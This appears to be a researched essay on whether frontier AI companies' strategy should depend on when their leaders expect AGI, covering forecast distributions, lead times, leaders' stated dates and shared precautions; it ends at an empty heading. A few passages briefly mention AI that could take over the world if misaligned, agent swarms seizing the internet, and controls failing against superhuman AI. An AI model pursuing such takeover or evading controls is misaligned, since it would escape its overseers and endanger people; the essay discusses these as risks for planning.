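# Should a frontier AI company's strategy depend on when its leaders expect AGI?

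## What is an AGI timeline, and which company decisions could depend on one?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Much of their planning depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Nobody knows when it will, and the leaders of these companies have quite different timelines.

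The companies have to spend money before they find out who is right. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so Anthropic had to decide early in 2026 how much computing capacity ("compute") it would have in 2027. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough compute for that growth to continue, and revenue then grew only fivefold or the growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt. If it bought too little, it could not serve all its customers. Compute is the most expensive of these decisions, but the value of hiring researchers, building safeguards and making public promises also depends on when AGI arrives.

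### AGI, transformative AI, takeoff and diffusion

The definition of AGI above is loose, and leaders interpret it differently. Two co-founders of DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, name nearly the same year for what look like different events. Legg separates "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, up to feats such as devising new scientific theories. He gives minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. That would put full AGI around 2031 to 2034. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, points to 2028 or 2029 for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon':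 AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports. His proposed test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

This vagueness causes more trouble as AI systems improve. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that current frontier AI already counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but accepts that this is debatable. For planning, he prefers to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation. His own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). He chose this threshold because any plan that matures after it is likely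 to be disrupted.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI reaches roughly human level. The AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), uses the word "takeoff" for the period from AGI, or from full automation of coding, to AI far beyond any human. The group thinks forecasting takeoff is at least as important as forecasting the date of AGI. Amodei expects what he calls a soft takeoff, a smooth but steep climb. In early 2026 he put the overall speed-up from AI coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier. A company that expects takeoff to last months rather than years has to finish more of its preparations before AGI appears.

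Diffusion lag is the delay between a capability existing and its producing large revenue or wide use. Amodei gives it as his main reason for not buying more compute. He suspects that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" is close, but he is less sure whether trillions of dollars in revenue would follow in one year, two years, or conceivably five. Big firms have to take a new tool through legal and security review, justify the expense, and roll it out to thousands of staff. Suppose two leaders agree on what AGI is and that it will arrive in 2028. If one expects a lag of one year and the other a lag of five, they expect the large revenue in 2029 and 2033 respectively. They have the same AGI timeline but would give very different revenue forecasts to whoever finances the data centres.

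### A timeline is a distribution

A timeline assigns probabilities to many possible dates, although people usually report only one date. Ord works through an example from Daniel Kokotajlo about when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project who once worked at OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. He is a leading figure among people with short timelines, which put much of the probability on the next few years. Long timelines put it on dates more than a decade away.

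The most likely single year, or mode, in Kokotajlo's distribution is 2028. Yet he gives only a 27 per cent chance that such a system will exist by then, because most of the probability lies in a long tail of later dates. The median, the date by which the chance reaches one half, falls in 2030. His 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050, with a 10 per cent chance of arrival on either side. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term. The chance of arrival is 28 per cent in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that, and 24 per cent later still.

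Reporting this as "2028" gives a year by which Kokotajlo thinks the event will probably not have happened. "2030", four years away, is better, but Ord expects nearly everyone to take "four years" to mean something like three to five. That leaves out the earlier and later possibilities, which both matter to a company. If a firm timed its data centres, safeguards and funding for 2030, there would be roughly a one-in-two chance that the event came before it was ready, and about a one-in-four chance that it would have to keep itself going until 2037 or later.

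Reporting a single year can also exaggerate how much a forecaster has changed their mind. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers had compared its old mode with figures based on newer medians. Like for like, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030. He then shortened his timelines. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company that had tied a two-year building programme to Kokotajlo's medians would have had to revise its plans more than once before construction finished.

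The group's August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), were slightly shorter again, and the group clarified that they are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. That condition matters especially to a frontier company, which partly decides how fast development goes. The date it plans around therefore depends to some extent on its own plans and those of its rivals.

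Wide distributions also overlap a good deal. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, eight years after Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. On his distribution, AI could well transform the world within a few years, but is more likely to take ten to twenty. He suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions.

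### Lead time and reversibility

How much a company should care whether Kokotajlo or Ord is closer to the truth depends first on lead time, the time between deciding on something and having it ready. If F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by date t, then something that takes L years to prepare will come too late with probability F(today + L).

Suppose a company starts work on a safeguard in early 2026 and finishes in one year. The chance that AGI arrives first is about 10 per cent on Kokotajlo's distribution and lower on Ord's. The company should start work either way. For a research programme that needs five years, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, while Kokotajlo's figures make it more likely than not that AGI arrives before the programme finishes. The two men define the event differently, so the comparison is rough. Their disagreement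 about dates could still decide whether the company pursues the five-year programme, though it hardly affects the one-year project.

With compute, the risk is building too early. If a company opens a data centre in 2028 because it expects AGI by then, Kokotajlo's numbers imply about a 73 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived. The diffusion lag adds to that risk.

The date also matters more when a company cannot easily undo the decision. Miles Brundage (2022), then at OpenAI, discussed this in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*. He started from David Collingridge's dilemma about governing technology: people who intervene early know too little, and by the time they know more, things are hard to change. Collingridge recommended proceeding in steps and preferring reversible ones. A company has to rely on a forecast when a choice binds it for five years, but has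 little need of one when it can undo the choice within a month and follow the evidence instead.

Six kinds of company decision could depend on when leaders expect AGI. The lead time for data centres comes from Amodei, who has to approve the purchases. The other lead times below are rough estimates based on the nature of the work.

| Decision | Lead time | How easily the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
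| Compute purchases | One to two years to build or reserve a data centre | Hard, because payments can run for years |
| Research agenda | Weeks to redirect existing staff; years to open a new field | Fairly easy, apart from the lost time |
| Pace of release | Days to months once a model exists | Easy before release; partial afterwards; impossible for a model that others can download and keep |
| Safety work | Months to test for a known danger; five years or more for some foundational research | Easy to stop, hard to make up after a late start |
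| Public commitments | Weeks to write; much longer to build the means of keeping them | Easy on paper, costly in trust |
| Corporate structure | Months to years, since boards, investors and sometimes regulators must agree | Hard, because other parties acquire rights |

The sums in the first row are very large. Anthropic reportedly plans at least ten gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, and OpenAI announced partnerships for more than thirty in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks*. A company has some freedom over how it uses the compute it has bought, but the bill stays the same. In Amodei's account, research gets more of the compute when customers want less than the company expected, and less when they want more.

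Research and safety work each have two lead times, a shorter one for reassigning people and a longer one for training them. Ord lists foundational research, a PhD and the founding of a new field among the efforts that take years to produce benefits. A safety team that decides in 2028 that it needs a new field would have to wait years for it.

Some of the short lead times in the table depend on longer ones. A company can postpone a release in an afternoon, but it can release a dangerous model safely only if it started work on safeguards long before. Drafting a promise to apply a certain protection at a certain level of capability takes a few weeks, but keeping that promise takes as long as putting the protection in place. Corporate structure also affects the other five decisions, because it determines who may change them and whose money is at stake when they do.

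### Two positions on how much the date matters

Some people hold that good strategy is nearly the same for any plausible date. Brundage argued for something close to this, based on his experience between 2020 and 2022. He and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images, but this did not help them prepare that much. People still had to examine each system as it appeared, including some risks that he thought nobody could have anticipated. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and get the attention of those who had ignored the forecasts. He saw no reason why AGI should be radically different. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that if new forecasts keep changing what you do, your plan may not have been robust enough.

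Others think the expected date should make an important difference to strategy. Patel argued to Amodei that someone who really expects a country of geniuses within one to three years should want something like $10 trillion of compute by 2029, and that Anthropic's caution would make more sense for someone with more moderate timelines. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argues more generally that most people should concentrate on short timelines. Its writer thinks that, leaving aside how likely each date is, effort does more good if AGI comes soon, because less of the world will have changed by then, making it easier to plan, and because the risks would be greater.

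Brundage was writing about governance, where people can often adjust as they go, while Patel was asking about a purchase that the buyer cannot reverse. Both could be right about their own case. One can test whether a given decision depends on the timeline by replacing Kokotajlo's distribution with Ord's, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the company should still do the same thing.

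## What dates do company leaders give, and how reliable are they?

A company's directors will usually hear their own chief executive's timeline before Kokotajlo's or Ord's. Amodei and Hassabis have both named dates in public several times, and Amodei sometimes attaches probabilities. In February 2026 he told Patel that he was 90 per cent sure of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Of the remaining 10 per cent, he assigned half to shocks that would delay the whole industry, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and half to doubts about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He put the odds of arrival within one to three years at about even, though this was more of a hunch. A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) made the near date conditional on the scaling laws,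 by which AI models improve predictably with more computing power, holding for another year or two.

Hassabis has changed his mind more. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The latest date in his range thus moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. Between those two statements, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2030, Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) reports. He no longer manages Google DeepMind day to day. Since a change of role announced in August, he has been Alphabet's chief scientist and the lab's chairman, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

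Other leaders have talked more about direction than about dates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* why the company had shut down video generation to concentrate on its text models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 1 December 2026 that progress had sped up that year and would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, published an essay in November that was mainly about human autonomy, according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued at Davos that AI must be useful to people and industries to attract investment, a test that a company can apply in any year.

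| When | Who | What they expected | What they meant by it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | Two to three years (2027–28) | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Free Press Journal, second-hand |
| 2025 | Amodei | 2026 or 2027 | A model able to do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields | Hindustan Times |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years (2030–35) | AGI | Tom's Guide |
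| January 2026 | Hassabis | 50 per cent by 2030 | AGI | Hindustan Times |
| February 2026 | Amodei | Even odds on one to three years; 90 per cent within ten | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Patel |
| April 2026 | Brockman | Text models are "going to go to AGI" | AGI, with no year | Kantrowitz |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Likely after a year or two more of scaling (2027–28) | "Powerful AI", his other name for the country of geniuses | Amodei |
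| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years (2028–29) | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Free Press Journal |
| November 2026 | Wang | "Superintelligence is Arriving" (his title) | Superintelligence, with no year | Exame |
| December 2026 | Altman | By the end of 2027, expectations of AI will have "totally changed" | No stated threshold | Business Standard |

Directors who wanted to hold a leader to one of these dates would first have to define the event it refers to. Even reports of Hassabis's proposed Einstein test differ. Free Press Journal describes it as whether an AI with knowledge only up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, while Exame, summarising the same magazine profile, gives a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 discoveries.

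### Outside forecasts

People who don't run AI companies give dates that range from slightly later than Amodei's to several decades later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The survey counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Half of the 80 per cent therefore falls before about 2050, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by that year and a later median date without the assumption.

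On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecasts in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 forecasters answered the first question and about 1,900 answered the second. Much of the four-year gap must come from the definitions, since the second question requires harder tests, such as assembling a model car.

The AI Futures Project and Ord give whole distributions, so one can read off a probability for any date and compare it with Amodei's.

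| Forecaster | Event | Chance by early 2029 | Chance further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Country of geniuses | About 50 per cent | 90 per cent by early 2036 |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28 per cent | 76 per cent by January 2037 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | – | 50 per cent by October 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 10 per cent | 50 per cent by 2038 |
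| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | – | About 40 per cent by 2050 |

Kokotajlo's row dates from early 2026, and his group has since shortened its forecasts slightly. The forecasts are also about different events, though all are demanding. Even so, the forecasters disagree most about the later years. Amodei gives a 10 per cent chance that the country of geniuses takes longer than ten years, while the institute's experts give about a 60 per cent chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never.

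### How earlier predictions turned out

In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which by his own dating meant the second half of 2025. In February 2026 he told Patel, "That happened, at least at some places", and gave Anthropic as an example. Anthropic's later figures suggest that his forecast was too early. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company put Claude's share of the code it merged in May 2026 at over 80 per cent. According to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026), Anthropic claims in the prospectus for its share sale that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September.

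These statements can all be true, because a model can write many lines that engineers later throw away. If we count only the code Anthropic kept, it seems to have passed 90 per cent between a few months and a year after the deadline. Anthropic is only one firm, and an unusually keen user of its own product. Amodei calls the share of lines a very weak criterion, and complains that people took his prediction to mean companies would need 90 per cent fewer engineers. Patel objected that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already write all the lines in a sense, so the share of lines is a poor measure of productivity.

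Amodei made a bolder forecast at Davos in January 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, he said, "We might be 6 to 12 months away" from a model that does everything software engineers do "end to end". That period ends in January 2027. A month after Davos, he gave Patel a range of one to two years for end-to-end coding, twice as long. Anthropic's September figure can't show whether the Davos forecast came true, since it covers writing code, while Amodei's own list of engineering work also includes setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos. Because he said "might", nobody will be able to prove him wrong even if no such model exists by January 2027.

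His AGI date has slipped, though less than sceptics might expect. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, quoted him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". That possibility is nearly gone, with 2026 almost over, although the 2026–27 window has another year to run. His January 2025 statement pointed to a period from January 2027 to January 2028, and his June 2026 statement pointed to mid-2027 to mid-2028. The window therefore moved back by about five months in seventeen. Someone who always says that AGI is two years away would have slipped by the full seventeen. This is only a rough measure, because the wording changed and the second statement is conditional.

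Altman said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to have had more effect on entry-level white-collar work by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this," according to The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that useless people could be pacified*. He had overestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. Patel made a related point to Amodei, saying that coding tools had spread quickly but he could not see the expected wave of new software. A few cases cannot establish a pattern, but these leaders seem to have been better at forecasting what models would be able to do than what would happen once people had them.

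Some forecasters have instead underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was doing so substantially, judging by recent benchmark results. Its expert panel also gave the 2050 date. Doing well on a benchmark is easier than doing every job, so the finding does not refute 2050, but it gives reason to expect the panel's date to move earlier. Hassabis's December 2025 range also looks too late by his own present view. Amodei told Patel in February that the technology had advanced about as he expected, but even he seems to have been surprised since. A video linked from CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) has a title to the effect that he did not appreciate how fast AI would progress.

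### Incentives and selection

The simplest reason to distrust the leaders' dates came from Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, who told Barfield in March 2025 that the companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Much more money is at stake now. Anthropic began going public in October with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and listed its shares in November. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that the company's value, which was expected to exceed $1 trillion, depends on AI continuing to spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", using AI to build better AI. A chief executive who told investors that AGI was due in 2045 would weaken the case for such a plan.

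Appealing to investors can also mean sounding less dramatic. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could in the filing, and played down the dangers. Leaders have political reasons to name a close date, too. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Amodei used his one-to-two-year estimate at Davos to argue against selling advanced chips to China. Someone who sincerely believes in a short timeline would do the same, so a date isn't false just because it is useful to a leader.

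Even sincere forecasts can be biased by who chooses to work at AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge University programme on the future of AI, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies that use them. Amodei seems to fit this pattern. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that in 2007 he told a friend the Singularity, the moment when AI surpasses the human brain, would arrive by 2040. He had no AI company to finance then, which counts against the idea that he invented his timeline for investors, but his early belief is what one would expect if the industry attracts believers. If it does, agreement among a company's senior staff is weak evidence that their timeline is right, because people who disagreed were less likely to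 join.

Academics may be biased too. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported by Barfield, over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the models of the past year and a half, and many respondents had presumably spent their careers on other approaches.

### What leaders know that outsiders do not

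Companies test their models before release and do not publish everything they measure. For pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, researchers have published how performance changes with computing power. Companies now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and Patel complained to Amodei that this stage has no public scaling law. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same kind of steady gain there across many kinds of tasks, not just the mathematics contests for which other companies have released results. If he is right, he had a reason for confidence in early 2026 that outside forecasters could not check.

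Such knowledge is useful mainly for short-term forecasts. When Brockman told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year", he was probably describing work he could already see. OpenAI's Astra model came out in September, and Mowshowitz, who follows such releases closely, found it impressive. Results from a half-finished model can support a forecast for the next six to twelve months, but they are much weaker evidence about whether progress will stall in 2031 or how quickly hospitals and banks will change the way they work.

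Brockman's decision to drop video generation is some evidence that he believes what he says, because OpenAI gave up a product line as a result. He could still be wrong. To learn whether inside knowledge makes leaders more accurate, a board needs forecasts that can be scored against what happens.

The timing of changes in leaders' dates could help show whether they reflect private information or only promotion. If leaders have useful private information, their dates should change before a model's release, and outside forecasts should move in the same direction after it. Promotion alone should not produce this pattern. Both Hassabis and the AI Futures Project shortened their forecasts during 2026, but this is weak evidence of private information because both could have been reacting to the same public releases. A board could ask its chief executive to record a probability of AGI by a given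 date before each major training run finishes, then compare it with an outside forecast from the same day.

Former employees are another source, since they know roughly what their old colleagues know and have less reason to promote the company. Exame reports that Jacob Coxon left both Anthropic and the industry in September 2026, saying that the companies were racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself. One resignation is only an anecdote, but a survey could separate the effects of pay, selection and knowledge by comparing the timelines of many former employees with those of current staff and of outsiders who held similar views before the former employees joined.

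Companies could also publish more of what they measure. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI promised in November 2026 to release its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI treats perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Outsiders could use this data to check a leader's forecasts if the leader had stated them in terms of perplexity beforehand.

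Leaders rarely make forecasts specific enough to score. In September 2026, Amodei warned that in six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That period runs from March to September 2027. To score the warning, one would need to know how likely Amodei thought this was and which test would show the capability.

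### How much weight a board should give its chief executive

Suppose a board takes Amodei's 50 per cent for early 2029 and averages Kokotajlo's 28 per cent and Ord's 10 per cent to get an outside estimate of 19 per cent. This requires ignoring the differences between their definitions. The board's own estimate is then 27 per cent if it gives the chief executive a quarter of the weight, and about 35 per cent if it gives him half. A quarter seems a reasonable start because it treats the chief executive as one well-informed forecaster among several, with a small discount for the incentives and for a record of forecasts that are right about direction but tend to be too early. The same rule applies to a leader with a late date, as Hassabis's year of revisions suggests.

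The weight given to a leader's forecast should depend on the question. A chief executive who can show the board internal test results deserves the most weight on what the company's next models will be able to do. Altman's mistake about jobs suggests that a leader's forecast of how fast customers will adopt those models deserves no more weight than a competent economist's.

The board should rely mainly on outside forecasters for the later years. Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions together imply a nearly 40 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the start of 2037, while Amodei puts the chance at 10 per cent for a similar date. Even if the board gives Amodei's estimate half the weight, there is about a one in four chance that the company will have to pay its bills for more than a decade without AGI.

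## Why do short and long timelines often call for the same preparations?

A board that accepts such a wide range of dates may still easily agree on next year's work. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, written in 2022 while he worked on policy research at OpenAI, Brundage thought the right actions were mostly the same across the range of dates that informed people argue about, although AGI in one year would call for different plans than AGI in a hundred years. In his view, developers should assess risks more rigorously, agree on when to publish sensitive research, and talk to each other so that they don't all reinvent the same safeguards. Competent people should join companies and governments, and regulation and basic safety research should get going.

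Several of these preparations help both now and later. A company that assesses the risks of its current model protects its current users, and its staff learn methods they will need for the next model. Brundage thought that gathering as much information as possible before a technology takes hold would help a little with Collingridge's dilemma, but that people often have to be present when a system appears if they are to have any effect. A company therefore needs capable people in place regardless of when it expects AGI.

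A published reply challenged Brundage's argument, and he conceded in the discussion under his post that paying for a favoured lab's compute could depend more on timelines.

When he left OpenAI in October 2024, Brundage still regarded many policy actions as fairly independent of the exact timeline, but he now thought forecasting was useful for getting people to take them. In 2022 he had thought that existing AI was alarming enough to persuade anyone open to persuasion, without going into the details of AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, and that someone has to explain credibly why it is. He pointed to COVID, which came after many warnings about pandemics.

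American policy in 2026 partly supports what Brundage thought in 2022. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government review their models before release. Less than a year earlier, the same administration had removed "safety" from the reviewing body's name. Officials may have come to expect AGI sooner, but they could equally have been alarmed by existing models, which would fit Brundage's view.

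A chief executive is badly placed to use dates this way. Brundage left the industry partly because people often dismiss its claims of urgency as hype. Ord warns in Forethought that when a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss whoever named it. He expects this to happen to some extent in 2027, because so many newspapers treated the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

### How different dates lead to the same plan

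People with different timelines sometimes agree on a precaution because their probability distributions overlap. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three gave substantial probability to the same years, as Forethought shows by overlaying the curves. Kokotajlo has since moved his distribution later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

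A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of B if AGI arrives before 2029 is worth taking if the probability of that arrival is higher than C/B. An emergency plan that costs $2 million and would prevent $50 million of damage is therefore worth having at any probability above 4 per cent. Kokotajlo's 28 per cent and Ord's 10 per cent are both well above that. If the plan cost $10 million, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and only Kokotajlo's estimate would justify it. People with different but overlapping forecasts will therefore agree mainly about cheap precautions, although Meta claims that its very expensive data centres also make sense under both short and long timelines.

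In other cases, two plans begin with the same step. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI is confident that from 2028 it will have systems that can make fairly significant discoveries. Someone who believes this and someone who doubts it should both want a good test of whether a model can do original research. The first needs it to know when to tighten safeguards, and the second to find out whether they are wrong. Their plans may differ after they see the results.

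People may also have to start a long project before they know whose forecast is right. Suppose one person expects AGI in year T₁, another expects it in a later year T₂, and a project that must be finished before AGI takes L years. The second person must start by T₂ − L. If L is longer than the gap between the two dates, that deadline falls before T₁, so the second person must start before finding out whether AGI arrives in T₁.

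Ord's example of such a project is the field of AI governance. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If a new field of safety research also takes ten years, someone who plans for Ord's median of 2038 has to start by 2028, two years before Kokotajlo's median. Someone who plans for 2030 might drop the idea, since a field founded now would mature around 2036, unless a partly developed field would still be worth having. It often is, because the first few dozen researchers can be useful long before there are hundreds.

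The gap between the camps has also narrowed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the older debate in an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years away, and they wanted to start immediately on safety research, security and international agreement because these could take decades. Their opponents saw no sign that such AI would arrive in the next 30 years and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Ord notes in his summary of the essay that many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years. Those timelines once counted as short, so the old argument for starting early now applies to the people who hold them.

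This convergence is far from universal. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts still give about a 60 per cent chance that AGI, on their demanding definition, arrives after 2050 or never. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, recalled that when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and one answered "not in our lifetimes".

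### What two opposing camps agreed to do

The best evidence that opponents can agree on preparations is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI's effects to the gradual spread of electricity or the internet. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Their co-authors on *Common Ground* included Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*. These three gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply.

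| Subject | What both sides accept | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, or training AI to behave as people intend | Nobody has solved it. Companies should fund research and also build controls that work without it. | The *AI 2027* group expects other controls to fail against superhuman AI. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on those controls more. |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, companies or government decisions. | The *AI 2027* group might hand over important decisions one day, after rigorous proof of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep the work of controlling AI. |
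| Openness | Developers should disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers. | No stated difference |
| Government | Officials need the expertise to follow AI development and evaluate models. | No stated difference |
| Wider use of AI | It is generally good, and it helps defenders prepare for threats such as cyberattacks. | The *AI 2027* group expects something far more disruptive to follow quickly. |
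| AI that improves AI | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it. | The *AI 2027* group expects an explosion in capability. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow it. |

The collaboration grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. All the signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group thought so "only barely". Much of their agreement on policy may come from expecting similar things over the next three years. In the Asterisk statement, they also accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the "normal technology" view would have failed or stopped being useful.

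In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others at the AI Futures Project went much further than the joint statement and proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Their plan would slow research, make the companies more transparent, and spread power among more companies and countries. Both sides had already endorsed transparency, but the joint statement doesn't commit Kapoor and Narayanan to slowing research. They have little reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay if they think real-world obstacles will slow AI anyway.

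### Safety plans without a date

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety plan that does not rely on a particular date. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah and colleagues call timelines highly uncertain but find powerful AI by 2030 plausible. They want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards the company can put in place quickly whenever it needs them, so they concentrate on methods that fit how it already trains and runs its models.

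In effect, Shah and colleagues try to shorten the lead time so that they don't have to predict when AGI will arrive. This "anytime" approach works for any date but favours early ones. It gives less attention to research that would require building AI in a quite different way, although there might be time for that research if AGI took until 2040. The paper is a research agenda, and Google DeepMind sets its capability thresholds in a separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The company revised that policy later in 2025 without replacing the research agenda.

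Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, describes a portfolio of research, which the company chose because it did not know how hard safety would turn out to be. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough to prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic can give more attention to misuse and social disruption. In an intermediate scenario, preventing one takes a great deal of science and engineering. If safety proves practically impossible, Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and warn everyone. Part of the research would help the company find out which scenario it was in.

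However, a problem's difficulty depends partly on when AGI arrives. A problem that takes ten years of research is an intermediate one if AGI comes in 2040, but if AGI comes in 2028, the company is effectively in the pessimistic scenario. A portfolio chosen only by difficulty could therefore contain too much work that would finish after AGI arrives. Anthropic has set out its operating rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and has revised them several times, so the essay is now mainly a guide to the company's early reasoning.

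### Four preparations, if AGI comes in 2028 or in 2040

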